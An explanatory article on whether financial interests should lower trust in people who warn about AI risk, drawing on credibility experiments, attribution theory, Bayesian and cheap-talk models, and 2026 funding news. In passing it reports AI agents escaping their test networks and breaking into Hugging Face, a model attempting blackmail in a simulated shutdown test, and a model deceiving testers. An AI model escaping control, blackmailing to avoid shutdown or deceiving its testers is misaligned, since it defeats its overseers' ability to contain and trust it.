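# How funding and financial interests affect the credibility of people who warn about AI risk

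## Who warns about AI risk, who pays them and what they stand to gain

Some researchers, executives and campaigners warn that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, either because people misuse it, for example to build a weapon, or because it acts against its makers' wishes. Some of them think this could lead to human extinction. Critics often reply that they profit from the warning, since a nonprofit needs donors and a company would like rules that hurt its competitors. This reply addresses the speaker's motives rather than the risk itself. For about seventy-five years, psychologists have studied how audiences react to a suspect speaker, in research on source credibility.

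The argument intensified in 2026. In July, a swarm of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped their networks during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI models. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that over the following months, researchers and chief executives called for AI development to slow down while their own companies kept releasing new models. In November, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its chief executive is among those who warn about AI risk, and people asking what they stand to gain could now cite that figure.

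### Source credibility and the discount

Source credibility is how believable an audience finds a speaker. It has two parts, perceived expertise (whether the audience thinks the speaker knows the subject) and perceived trustworthiness (whether the audience thinks the speaker will be honest about it). Suppose a structural engineer with years of experience inspecting buildings tells tenants that their balconies are about to fall. The tenants then learn that her own firm would get the repair contract. Her expertise hasn't changed, so if the tenants now believe her less, it is because they trust her less.

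The contract is a vested interest, meaning something the speaker stands to gain or lose if the audience accepts the claim. The interest is usually money, but it can also be a job, equity, grants, status or political advantage. The credibility discount is the fall in belief or trust when the audience learns of the interest or suspects it. If 80 of 100 tenants believed the engineer before they heard about the contract and 60 believe her afterwards, the discount is 20 percentage points. Belief and trust can change separately, so tenants may trust the engineer less but still believe her warning and stay off the balcony.

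The classic measurement comes from *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951). The researchers gave Yale history students short articles on four controversies of the day and varied the name at the foot of each. They attributed one article, on whether a practical atomic submarine could yet be built, to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer for some students and to *Pravda*, the Soviet newspaper, for others. In a questionnaire five days earlier, 94% of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, against 1% for *Pravda*.

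Across the four topics, opinion moved toward the article's conclusion in a net 23.0% of cases when the article carried a trusted name and 6.6% when it carried a distrusted one. On submarines, the figures were 36% for Oppenheimer and zero for *Pravda*. The students learned the facts about equally well, answering 84.0% of quiz questions correctly for trusted sources and 81.5% for distrusted ones, so they had evidently read the distrusted articles about as attentively. Four weeks later, they had started to accept the distrusted material. Hovland and Weiss thought this was because the students no longer connected the content with its source.

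The 16-point gap can't be attributed to vested interest alone, because Oppenheimer and *Pravda* also differed in expertise, politics and reputation. Hovland and Weiss described their sources as trustworthy and untrustworthy, but a Macmillan social psychology textbook presents the antihistamine article as a comparison of expert and nonexpert sources, and the design allows both readings. The effect also varied widely by topic. On the future of movie theaters, a gossip columnist whom few students trusted shifted slightly more opinions than *Fortune* magazine did. The main analysis rests on 61 undergraduates, and none of them read an article by a physicist who owned shares in a submarine yard. An expert with that kind of financial stake is roughly the case that matters for AI. The study therefore supports only a modest conclusion about AI warnings, that the same words can move people more or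 less depending on who they think is speaking.

*The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004), a review of five decades of experiments, concluded that credible sources are generally more persuasive, but that high credibility is a liability under some conditions. Hanimann, Heimann and colleagues reviewed 259 quantitative studies published between 1951 and 2018 and found no consensus on how to define or measure credibility. Two experiments that report an effect on "credibility" may therefore have measured different things, so it is worth checking which questions the participants answered.

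### The speakers and their stakes

Warnings about AI risk come mostly from safety organizations, frontier labs, academics and investors. Safety organizations are nonprofits that research AI risk or campaign on it. Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models, and their leaders, some of their employees and people who have resigned from them all issue warnings. The table gives the typical stakes of each group. The last two columns are partly inferred from what each group holds, and some individuals don't fit the pattern.

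| Speaker | Who pays them | What they gain if people believe the warning | What they lose if people believe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety organizations | Mostly philanthropic donors | Grants, staff, influence on policy | Future gifts from donors whose wealth is in AI shares |
| Frontier lab leaders | Their company, usually in shares as well as salary | Rules that burden rivals; a name for responsibility among customers | Sales and share value in a slowdown; goodwill of a hostile government |
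| Lab employees | The same company, in salary and shares | Bigger budgets and more say for safety teams | Value of shares they cannot yet sell; standing at work |
| People who have resigned | Savings and any shares they kept, then a new employer | Attention; openings in safety work | Value of the shares they kept; a way back into the labs |
| Academics | Universities and grants, some from technology fortunes | Research money, prominence | Goodwill of companies and donors who supply computing power |
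| Investors | Returns on what they own | A higher price for companies that look careful | Value of AI holdings if regulation bites |

Almost everyone listed here has an entry in both of the last two columns. A speaker's critics tend to quote one column and defenders the other.

Safety organizations most clearly depend on the problem for their income, because donors fund work on AI risk only as long as they think the risk is serious. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, one of two groups OpenAI brought in to investigate its agents after the Hugging Face break-in, is funded by a $36 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving. If the world concluded next year that AI was safe, donors would probably not renew such a grant.

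But there is also an opposite incentive, which people mention less often. The foundation's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of the labs is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". On that view, a safety organization that persuaded governments to halt the labs would make its own prospective donors poorer. This incentive is probably weak for now, because the $40 billion is a projection and, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, charities in fields from global health to animal welfare are hoping for the same money.

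Lab leaders have far more to gain or lose. Their warnings can help sell their companies' products. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* describes AI's enormous risk, together with its enormous potential, as in some ways Anthropic's main selling point, because the company courts business customers by stressing how careful it is. Warnings can also hurt competitors. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, an opinion piece hostile to Anthropic, argues that the company wants federal restrictions that would disadvantage its rivals, and that it casts suspicion on open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, because they threaten its closed, expensive models.

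Anthropic, however, told investors in its stock market filing that a serious safety incident at any lab could bring public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses that could adversely affect our business". It also listed its public positions on AI safety as a separate business risk. According to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report that relays Politico, Anthropic named investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government procurement among the possible consequences.

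Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. KSL values the pledged share at $112 billion at the listing price, which implies that the founders would keep about $28 billion between them. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has a fortune that comes largely from hundreds of startup investments rather than from OpenAI equity, according to the news site Observer. A critic who says that "the CEOs" profit from fear therefore needs to specify which CEO and which asset.

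The same filing shows how hard it can be to infer an interest from a statement. Anthropic wrote there that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and it gave 93 of 335 pages to risks of all kinds. The warning could be salesmanship, since it implies that the product is powerful. It could also be a candid admission, because the company's value depends on the spread of the technology it warns about, a tension that CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* points out. Or it could be ordinary legal caution. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies about to go public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Securities law requires them to, and a company that leaves a risk out may be sued later. Legal caution surely explains a good part of the 93 pages, but it explains less well why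 the chief executive says similar things in speeches and essays, where no law requires it.

Employees share the company's fortunes on a smaller scale. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares, shortly after a funding round that valued the company at $380 billion. By the time it listed in November, the company was worth about four times as much. Many employees could not sell or give away the bulk of their shares until the following spring, so any of them who persuaded the public that winter to rein in the labs would have risked lowering the value of their own shares. But a safety researcher who wants a larger share of the company's computing power also has a career reason to emphasize the danger. Hindustan Times reports that, according to Anthropic,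 about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July.

Resigning from an AI lab changes what a critic stands to gain or lose but doesn't remove every personal interest. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the labs of gambling with lives. He lost the shares that had not yet vested, meaning those he had not yet earned the right to keep. He still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, and after some public ridicule he promised its full value to AI safety organizations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). He now plans to work for a nonprofit. Listeners can cite the attention and his next job as reasons to doubt him, or the lost shares and the pledge as reasons to believe him.

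Academics seem the most financially independent, since their university salaries do not depend on whether AI is dangerous, but their research money may come from people with ties to the industry. Observer reports that Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive and an AI investor, supports fellows through a programme called AI2050, and that the Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang and his wife have bought computing capacity worth $108.3 million and donated it to universities and nonprofits. A professor who relies on such gifts has some reason to keep quiet about catastrophe, though the donations alone do not show whether they change what anyone says.

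A few investors fund both AI companies and work on the dangers of AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funds research into whether AI threatens humanity, and *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* names him among Anthropic's early backers. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds Coefficient Giving, also invested early in Anthropic. In 2025 he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved that stake into a nonprofit vehicle, partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest", as she told Forbes India in *Change agents*. The couple will not personally profit from the stake, but they still have a reason to care about Anthropic's share price, since the returns are to go to causes they choose. Transformer, which reports on these ties, discloses in its article on the Anthropic staff that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder.

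For many of these people, whether they stand to gain or lose depends on the remedy they propose. A lab that already has its chips may benefit from a warning that leads to restrictions on chip exports, but a warning that leads to a halt in training larger models would badly hurt the same lab. Someone who hears only that AI is dangerous cannot tell which way the speaker's interests lie.

### Three questions that people run together

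Experiments and surveys can show whether audiences discount speakers who have a stake. Whether audiences should do so depends on whether the speaker would have said the same thing if it were false. Finding out whether the warning is true requires examining AI systems and what people do with them, rather than the speaker's finances.

Whether people believe a warning, whether they should, and whether it is true are separate questions. Tenants may wrongly ignore an honest engineer because of the contract. If she instead condemns every balcony she sees, they are right to disregard her warning because it is very weak evidence, but the balcony may still fall. They need a second inspection, because looking further into her finances won't show whether the balcony is safe.

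Wilcox's article shows how easily people can confuse whether a source is trustworthy with whether its warnings are true. He writes of Anthropic's "relentless, sci-fi warnings" and asks who benefits from them, citing the company's lobbying, its valuation and the donors behind sympathetic nonprofits. These facts bear on how far to trust Anthropic, but not on what an AI model can do. He also mentions that the model Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer in 84% of runs of an extreme simulated shutdown test. He presents this as proof that Anthropic is hypocritical and has no business lecturing others. But it is the only evidence he cites about whether the warnings are true, and it supports them, though an extreme simulation is limited evidence about ordinary use.

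People who defend the warnings also argue from motive. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger thezvi answers the charge that the warnings are marketing by noting that labs discourage their current employees from discussing catastrophic risk in public, through cultural pressure and sometimes by withholding permission. He argues that companies that wanted to spread fear for profit would not silence their own staff. The point is fair but incomplete, since a company might profit from its chief executive's polished warnings and still not want engineers to improvise their own. It makes a marketing plot less likely but leaves open whether the danger is real, because people with no commercial motive can also be wrong about AI.

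## Theory: how much an interest should lower belief

When the engineer tells the tenants that their balconies are about to fall, they may think she says so because the balconies are unsafe or because she wants the repair contract. Attribution theory is the branch of social psychology that studies how people choose between such explanations. Two of its rules come from Harold Kelley, who summarized his work in *The processes of causal attribution* (1973).

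Kelley's discounting principle holds that people give a cause less credit for an event when they can see another plausible cause. Once the tenants hear about the contract, they can explain the warning without assuming that the balconies are dangerous. His augmentation principle holds that people give a cause more credit when the event happens despite an obstacle. If the engineer's own firm had built the balconies and would have to pay for the repairs, she would have had a strong reason to keep quiet, and the tenants would conclude from her warning that the balconies must be dangerous.

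People don't always follow these rules. In *When discounting fails*, Rosenfield and Stephan (1977) showed 125 students a video of a man, Bob, insulting another member of a discussion group. Beforehand, they gave the students information about Bob's temperament and the group's attitude to open hostility. Discounting predicts that the more the group approved of hostility, the less the students would blame Bob's nature, but the group's attitude made no reliable difference. Students who knew only that Bob had boxed and played football rated the role of his nature at 7.1 out of 11 when most of the group approved of hostility, and at 7.6 when everyone did.

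After a second experiment, Rosenfield and Stephan suggested that people may discount a cause only when they have no earlier information about it. If that holds for AI, learning who funds whom may have little effect on people who have already studied the evidence, and would mostly lower belief among those who know little about the subject.

### Honest but one-sided, or dishonest

Discounting leaves open what exactly is wrong with the engineer's word. Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken offered a fuller account. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) sets it out step by step. Listeners use a speaker's background and situation to predict what the speaker will say. After hearing the message, they consider why the speaker said it. If they expected the message, they attribute it at least partly to the speaker's circumstances, judge it biased and change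 their opinions less. They attribute a message that contradicts their expectation to the facts.

The expectation can rest on a suspicion of either knowledge bias or reporting bias. Listeners who suspect knowledge bias think the speaker has a one-sided view of the facts because of their background. Listeners who suspect reporting bias think the speaker knows the facts but won't state them honestly, perhaps because the audience would dislike them. In Eagly, Wood and Chaiken's experiment with a fictional candidate for mayor, people thought a speaker with an apparent knowledge bias was sincere, but the speaker still persuaded them less.

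People who argue about AI warnings often mix up these suspicions. A researcher who has spent ten years at an organization that hires people who worry about AI may have a knowledge bias. Calling him a liar is unfair, but showing that he is sincere doesn't answer the suspicion, because people who hold it don't doubt his sincerity. A chief executive who privately thinks the risk is tiny and exaggerates it to obtain helpful rules would have a reporting bias, and the suspicion about him would be that he is insincere.

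Wood expected the account to fail for extreme messages. She predicted that listeners will call a position very far from their own biased, whether or not it suits the speaker. A person who finds the idea of human extinction absurd might then give no extra credit even to a speaker who loses a fortune by talking about it.

*Individual Versus Group Interest Violation* (Petty, Fleming and colleagues, 2001) adds another limit. Someone who argues against their personal interest looks selfless, but someone who argues against their own group's interest looks partly selfless and partly disloyal, and the two impressions may cancel out. The listener is then surprised and examines the message more closely, but doesn't trust the speaker any more than before. A lab employee who publicly criticizes the lab argues against both interests, since she risks her own shares and lets down her colleagues.

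### A worked example

Attribution theory predicts which way belief will move but gives no measure of how far it should move. A listener who is willing to put numbers on a suspicion can work that out with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that some AI risk is real. An expert with nothing to gain would warn about it with probability 0.8 if it is real and 0.1 if it is not. The warning is therefore 8 times as likely if the risk is real than if it isn't, and this number is called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the listener's starting odds of 1 to 9 by 8 gives odds of 8 to 9, or a probability of 47%.

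Now suppose the expert belongs to a group with a stake in the warning. Half of the group would warn whether or not the risk is real, and the other half behave like the disinterested expert. If the risk is real, the chance of a warning is 0.5 plus half of 0.8, or 0.9. If it isn't, the chance is 0.5 plus half of 0.1, or 0.55. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.64, so the same warning from an equally qualified person raises the listener's belief in the risk from 10% to only 15%.

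The result depends heavily on the guess that half the group would warn regardless. The table repeats the calculation for other guesses.

| Share who would warn whatever the facts | Chance of a warning if the risk is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8.0 | 47% |
| One in ten | 0.82 | 0.19 | 4.3 | 32% |
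| One in four | 0.85 | 0.325 | 2.6 | 23% |
| Half | 0.90 | 0.55 | 1.64 | 15% |
| Nine in ten | 0.98 | 0.91 | 1.08 | 11% |
| All | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 10% |

Even a small share of speakers who would warn regardless can substantially lower belief in a warning. If only one speaker in ten is like this, belief after the warning drops from 47% to 32%, because disinterested experts seldom raise false alarms and a few automatic warners nearly double the rate of false alarms. So a critic doesn't need to show that most safety researchers are compromised to justify a sizable discount.

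But belief never falls below the 10% where it started. A warning from a speaker with a stake is weak evidence that the risk is real, or at worst no evidence. Someone who hears that a lab profits from fear and ends up more confident that AI is safe than they were before the warning has made a mistake, unless they think the lab would be less likely to warn about a real danger than an imaginary one.

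The calculation also treats knowledge bias and reporting bias alike. The half who warn regardless may be lying, or they may honestly read any evidence as alarming. The difference doesn't change how much a listener should believe the warning, but it matters a great deal for what might fix the problem.

A researcher could count how many of the balconies condemned by building inspectors turned out to be sound. There is no comparable record for AI warnings, because no AI catastrophe of the kind people warn about has happened, so two reasonable listeners can put the same speaker in different rows of the table. Predictions about nearer events, such as whether AI agents will break out of a test, come true or fail within a few years. A speaker's record on those gives some idea of how often they raise false alarms, although someone can be right about escaping agents and wrong about extinction.

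### Warnings that hurt the speaker

Suppose instead that the interest pushes toward silence. The experts work at a lab and own shares that would fall if the public became alarmed, so half of those who would otherwise have warned say nothing. If the shares have this effect regardless of what the experts know, the chance of a warning drops from 0.8 to 0.4 if the risk is real, and from 0.1 to 0.05 if it is not. The ratio is still 8, so the listener ends up 47% confident that the risk is real, the same as after a warning from a disinterested expert. The warning is no stronger as evidence, even though the employee who gave it risked a good deal of money.

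A warning that costs the speaker money deserves extra belief only if the cost is more likely to silence people with weak grounds than people with strong ones. Suppose that half of those who would warn have strong grounds if the risk is real, but only one in ten does if it isn't (perhaps because of a misleading test result that would fool anyone). If the prospect of losing money silences everyone with weak grounds and no one with strong grounds, the chance of a warning becomes 0.4 if the risk is real and 0.01 if it isn't. The ratio rises to 40, and the listener's belief that the risk is real rises to 82%.

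Both stories involve the same sacrifice and look the same to an outsider, who sees only a resignation letter. If the prospect of that sacrifice makes employees check that they are right before speaking out, it provides the kind of screening that raises the ratio. But if the people who speak out are just those who are bold or already rich, the listener learns nothing extra about the risk from their sacrifice.

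Having to make a sacrifice to speak can even make warnings less reliable. Suppose one expert in twenty is a zealot who would warn regardless of the facts or the sacrifice. When speaking requires no sacrifice, the ratio for the whole group is 5.6. If a sacrifice then deters half of the ordinary experts, regardless of their grounds, and none of the zealots, the ratio falls to 4.4 because zealots make up a larger share of those who still speak. Kelley's augmentation principle predicts that the sacrifice will impress listeners in any of these cases, so they may well give too much credit for it.

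With lab leaders, it is often unclear whether a warning helps or hurts the speaker. A listener might think a chief executive is equally likely to belong to the eager group, where half would warn regardless, or the reluctant group, where only those with strong grounds would speak. The listener should first average the two groups' probabilities of warning, which gives 0.65 if the risk is real and 0.28 if it is not. The ratio is 2.3, which leads to a belief of about 21%. This is well below the midpoint between 15% and 82%, the beliefs that would follow a warning from a speaker known to be eager or reluctant, because eager speakers warn far more often and a warning is therefore evidence that the speaker is eager.

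People make some claims only when they have strong grounds, which also explains a result about political advisers. In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert modelled a rational decision maker who relies on imperfect advice, and showed that she should sometimes prefer advisers who lean her way. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the argument to foreign policy. Myers argues that when a biased adviser recommends something unexpected, the leader learns of dangers in a proposal that a neutral adviser could not have revealed.

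The invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a minister will halt the training of larger AI models only if she thinks a catastrophe is more likely than not. A warning from the neutral expert raises her estimate to 47%, so she does nothing. She would also have done nothing if he had been reassuring, so consulting him could not change her decision. A warning from the reluctant adviser, who dislikes restrictions and speaks up only on strong grounds, raises her estimate to 82%, and she halts the training.

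The reluctant adviser cannot change the decision of a minister who would order precautions at anything above 5%. She starts at 10%, so she already intends to act. The neutral expert's silence would lower her estimate to 2.4%, and she would no longer order precautions. The reluctant adviser's silence would lower it only to 6%, since he would probably have kept quiet anyway. So people who are hard to alarm about AI can learn most from a worried industry insider, while people who are already alarmed can learn more from someone who usually warns, for example when a safety organization whose grants depend on a danger announces that it has passed.

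### Talk that costs nothing

Most warnings require the speaker to give up very little. Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when the speaker gives up nothing by making it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) examines how much cheap talk can convey when the speaker knows more than the listener and wants something slightly different. The listener in the model knows about the speaker's interest and allows for it.

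Suppose the seriousness of an AI risk lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. The speaker knows the value. The listener wants to choose a response equal to it, but the speaker wants the response to be 0.1 higher. If the listener took precise figures at face value, a speaker who knew the risk to be 0.4 would say 0.5. The listener would learn to subtract 0.1, the speaker would start adding 0.2, and the figures would soon mean nothing.

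The speaker can still be credible if she is less precise, saying "low" for any risk below 0.3 and "high" for any risk above it. The listener responds with the midpoint of the range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A speaker who sees a risk of exactly 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, halfway between the two, so she has no reason to prefer either word. Anyone who sees a lower risk does better by honestly saying "low".

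These figures come from a formula in *Lecture 4*, Wolitzky's (2024) teaching notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The formula also shows that a gap of 0.02 between what the two people want allows five grades of seriousness, and that with a gap of 0.25 or more the listener does best to ignore the speaker. The listener learns more from talk when the two people's interests are closer, which is the result that made Crawford and Sobel (1982) famous. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in one of that paper's proofs in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, and the theorem still holds.

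On this reasoning, a listener should be wary of precise claims from speakers with a stake. If a lab leader puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%, the listener may be justified in concluding little more than that the risk is serious. The model also implies that a campaigner who wants the public as frightened as possible, whatever the truth, conveys no information by saying that AI is dangerous.

Such a campaigner may still be believable about comparisons. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two products who only wants to make a sale. She can truthfully say which is better because she earns the same either way, and doing so raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, a safety organization that raises money on AI risk in general could credibly say whether it worries more about terrorists misusing AI or about people losing control of it. But Wolitzky doubts that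 the result is robust, because a speaker who even slightly prefers one answer may give that answer whether or not it is true. An organization that has just received a large biosecurity grant would have such a preference.

Real speakers also seem to be more honest than the theory predicts. In the laboratory tests reported in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2009), less information got through as the players' interests diverged, as expected, but the senders' messages were consistently more informative than the model predicted. One likely reason is that many people dislike lying even when it would benefit them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a range and situations where speakers can withhold information but cannot lie at the other. Most public warnings about AI probably fall in between, because a researcher caught inventing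 results would lose her reputation, but nobody can catch her exaggerating a hunch.

### Paying to be believed

A speaker whom nobody believes can try to prove her sincerity by accepting a loss. Economists have studied a stark version of this, in which she publicly destroys some of her own money. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik 2005) explains that earlier work by David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks examined how this can allow kinds of communication that talk alone does not.

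An act is a costly signal of sincerity if an insincere speaker would find it too expensive to imitate. Suppose that resigning in protest costs a lab employee $2 million in shares. A sincere employee, who expects a catastrophe, would pay up to $3 million to make the public listen. An insincere one expects to gain only $1 million from the publicity and job offers. Only the sincere employee would resign, so the public can infer from a resignation that the employee believes the warning.

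If the insincere employee expected the publicity to earn him $5 million through a new company selling safety software, he would resign too, and giving up $2 million would not be evidence of his sincerity. Listeners therefore have to compare the sacrifice with what an insincere person could hope to gain from it. Newspaper reports usually give the size of the sacrifice but not the possible gain, which is much harder to find out.

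A costly signal also addresses only one of the two suspicions, reporting bias, because it can show that the speaker believes the warning. A person with a one-sided view of the facts may be just as willing to send the signal as a well-informed one. In the worked example, where half of the speakers would warn regardless, suppose that all of them are insincere and that having to resign deters every one. If it also deters half of the honest experts at random, the ratio rises from 1.64 back to 8, the value for an expert with nothing to gain. It rises above 8 only if having to resign also makes honest experts check the grounds for their warning.

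### Many voices and one funder

When critics question one speaker's motives, defenders often point to how many other experts agree. If three disinterested experts reach the same conclusion independently, their likelihood ratios multiply. With a ratio of 8 each, the combined ratio is 512, which raises a listener's belief from 10% to 98%. If all three are repeating the same report, the listener has in effect heard one warning, and belief should rise only to 47%.

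A shared funder can create the same problem. Suppose that three researchers live on grants from one donor. There is an even chance that the donor pressures them enough that all three will warn whatever they find. Otherwise, they behave like disinterested experts. When all three warn, the ratio is about 1.5 and the listener's belief ends up at 14%, slightly below the 15% that a warning from one such researcher alone would have produced. Disinterested experts sometimes disagree, so a unanimous warning makes it more likely that the donor pressured them.

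If two of the three warn and the third says there is nothing to worry about, the listener can rule out the donor's influence, because it would have produced three warnings. The two warnings then count in full, and even after allowing for the dissenter, belief rises to 61%, compared with 14% when all three warn. A real donor's influence is never so complete, so the true gap would be smaller. Still, open disagreement among a foundation's grantees is good evidence that the foundation doesn't dictate their conclusions, and an organization that keeps its dissenters quiet to look united may be hurting its own case.

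Funding can make warnings less informative even if no donor pressures anyone. In a field of 100 disinterested experts like the one in the example, about 80 would warn if the risk were real and about 10 if it were not. A donor who wants to fund ten worried researchers could find them in either case. All ten would be sincere, and the money would not have changed what they said, but a listener would learn almost nothing from the fact that ten funded researchers are worried. The listener would learn more from knowing what share of all the experts who studied the question ended up worried, including those whom nobody pays to talk about it.

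The same reasoning applies to colleagues at one company. Employees of a frontier lab see the same internal results, hear the same opinions at work, and have savings that depend on the same share price. Fifty of their signatures on an open letter are stronger evidence than one, because fifty people have more chances to notice a mistake, but they are much weaker evidence than fifty separate investigations.

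Listeners do better with advisers whose interests conflict. Wolitzky describes a case where two advisers know the truth and the listener can respond to any disagreement with an action they would both hate. Each adviser then does best to tell the truth as long as the other does. Wolitzky concedes that this is not necessarily realistic, and advisers with the same funder could agree on a story beforehand. Still, when a lab and its fiercest critics describe an incident the same way, the listener has better reason to believe the description than if ten allies of either side had repeated it.

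### Is it ad hominem to mention the money?

People accused of warning for money often reply that the accusation is ad hominem, an attack on the person instead of the argument. Textbooks call an attack based on someone's job or finances a circumstantial ad hominem. Whether it is a fallacy depends on what the person giving the warning has asked listeners to accept.

If the engineer says "I have inspected these balconies and they will fall", she is asking the tenants to take her word for it. This is testimony, so everything above about likelihood ratios applies, and it is fair to mention her repair contract. But if she gives them a photograph of a rusted-through bracket that they can go outside and check, her contract has no bearing on whether the bracket is rusted.

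Many AI warnings contain both kinds of claim. A researcher might report that a freely downloadable model deceived its testers in an experiment that anyone with the right equipment can repeat, then add that she thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe. Her funding is a reasonable ground for doubting the 20% but not the experiment. When a lab describes an internal test of an unreleased model, outsiders have to treat the description as testimony, however technical it sounds, until the lab lets someone else rerun the test.

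A financial interest can matter even when an argument is sound, because speakers choose which arguments to present. A researcher with a financial stake could run ten experiments and publish only the one with an alarming result. Even if that experiment was sound, readers would get a false picture of the evidence. The researcher's funding is a good reason to ask about the unpublished experiments, but it doesn't justify dismissing the published one.

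Checking takes effort, and listeners make that effort only when they have a reason to. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, had about 200 students read an interview in which a university administrator argued for a change, such as sleeping less or moving to a three-term year. The interview contained either two arguments or six, and the administrator either praised undergraduates or insulted them. Students who expected to discuss the topic later were persuaded more by six arguments than by two, whether or not they liked the administrator. Those who expected to discuss a different topic were persuaded more when he was likable, regardless of how many arguments they read.

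The study looked at likability and term dates, so it is only suggestive about how financial interests affect warnings of extinction from AI. It does fit the idea that people rely on what they know about the speaker when a topic doesn't seem to affect them personally, and much of the public may see AI risk that way. For those people, news about a researcher's funding could reduce her credibility more than a flaw in her experiment would.

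Suspicion can also make people read more carefully. Petty and colleagues explain that listeners who care about being right examine a speaker's arguments when he says what suits him, but tend to assume he is honest and check less when he gives something up to take a position. People could therefore miss a weak argument from an employee who has just resigned, even if they would have noticed it in a company's press release.

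## Experiments that reveal a speaker's funding or bias

In the worked example, the value of a warning depended on a guess about how many speakers would give it regardless of the facts. Real listeners seldom put a number on that guess. To find out what they do instead, researchers give everyone the same message, tell a randomly chosen group something unfavorable about its source, and compare that group's responses with the others'. Most of these experiments concern drugs, food, climate change or election campaigns. One used an AI chatbot, but none involved a person warning about AI, so the results apply only partly to AI warnings.

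### A discount that fades

Four weeks after the Yale students read their articles, Hovland and Weiss gave them the same questionnaire again without notice. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen by a net 10.7 percentage points since the first test, while agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by 7.4. Overall, the articles had shifted opinion in about 12% of cases under a trusted name and 14% under a distrusted one, so the 16-point advantage that trusted sources had on the first test was gone.

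Psychologists call the delayed rise a sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss explained it by suggesting that the students had stopped connecting the content with its source. Their memory data fit this explanation loosely. After four weeks, 55% of students who had initially disagreed with a distrusted source could still name it, compared with 77% of those who had agreed with it.

If this explanation is right, a reminder of the source should bring the discount back. Herbert Kelman and Hovland tested this in 1953. *The Effects of Source Credibility* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) includes their data in a meta-analysis, which statistically pools many experiments. Right after the message, people who heard it from a credible source were 0.35 standard deviations more persuaded than those who heard it from a noncredible one. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread, and a gap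 of 0.35 means that about 64% of the first group were more persuaded than the average member of the second. Three weeks later, the gap was 0.02 among people who got no reminder of the source and 0.75 among people who got one.

Across all 53 data sets, which cover about 4,500 people, the average gap was also 0.35 at first and had shrunk to 0.21 when the researchers tested people again, typically about two weeks later. These averages probably overstate the effect of credibility, because Kumkale and colleagues left out experiments in which participants did not see the supposedly dubious source as less credible, and many real-life attacks on a speaker's credibility fail in that way.

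Hovland and Weiss doubted that the sleeper effect would occur when a speaker and a position are so closely linked that thinking of one brings the other to mind. That may be true of the best-known lab leaders, whose names come up in much of the news about AI danger. A reader of a report by an obscure safety organization is more likely to remember the danger and forget who described it. Critics who mention the organization's donors every time the subject comes up would remind the reader of the source.

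Hovland and Weiss pointed out another gap in their original experiment. No students read the articles without a named source, so *Pravda* may have made the articles less persuasive, or Oppenheimer may have made them more persuasive. With AI, it would likewise be hard to tell whether people believe a lab leader less than his arguments deserve or only give an independent professor extra credit. Many later experiments on funding solve this problem by leaving out the funder's name for some participants.

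### Company money in medicine and food research

Medicine is a convenient field for such tests because a summary of a drug trial can naturally include who funded it. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues asked American physicians to judge summaries of invented trials, varying both how rigorous each trial was and who had funded it. The physicians noticed differences in rigour, but they also had less confidence in trials funded by a drug company and were less willing to prescribe the drugs, even when the trials were rigorous.

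A fixed penalty of that kind is hard to justify in full, because good methods limit how far a sponsor can distort a result. Some penalty may still be justified, because good methods don't prevent selective publication.

Two other trials with doctors found a much smaller effect. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* describes an experiment with Dutch psychiatrists, in which 206 judged a summary that disclosed industry funding and 187 judged one that didn't. The average credibility rating was 4.64 with the disclosure and 4.76 without it. Chance could easily explain a difference that small, and the data suggest that any reduction from disclosure was no more than about half a point.

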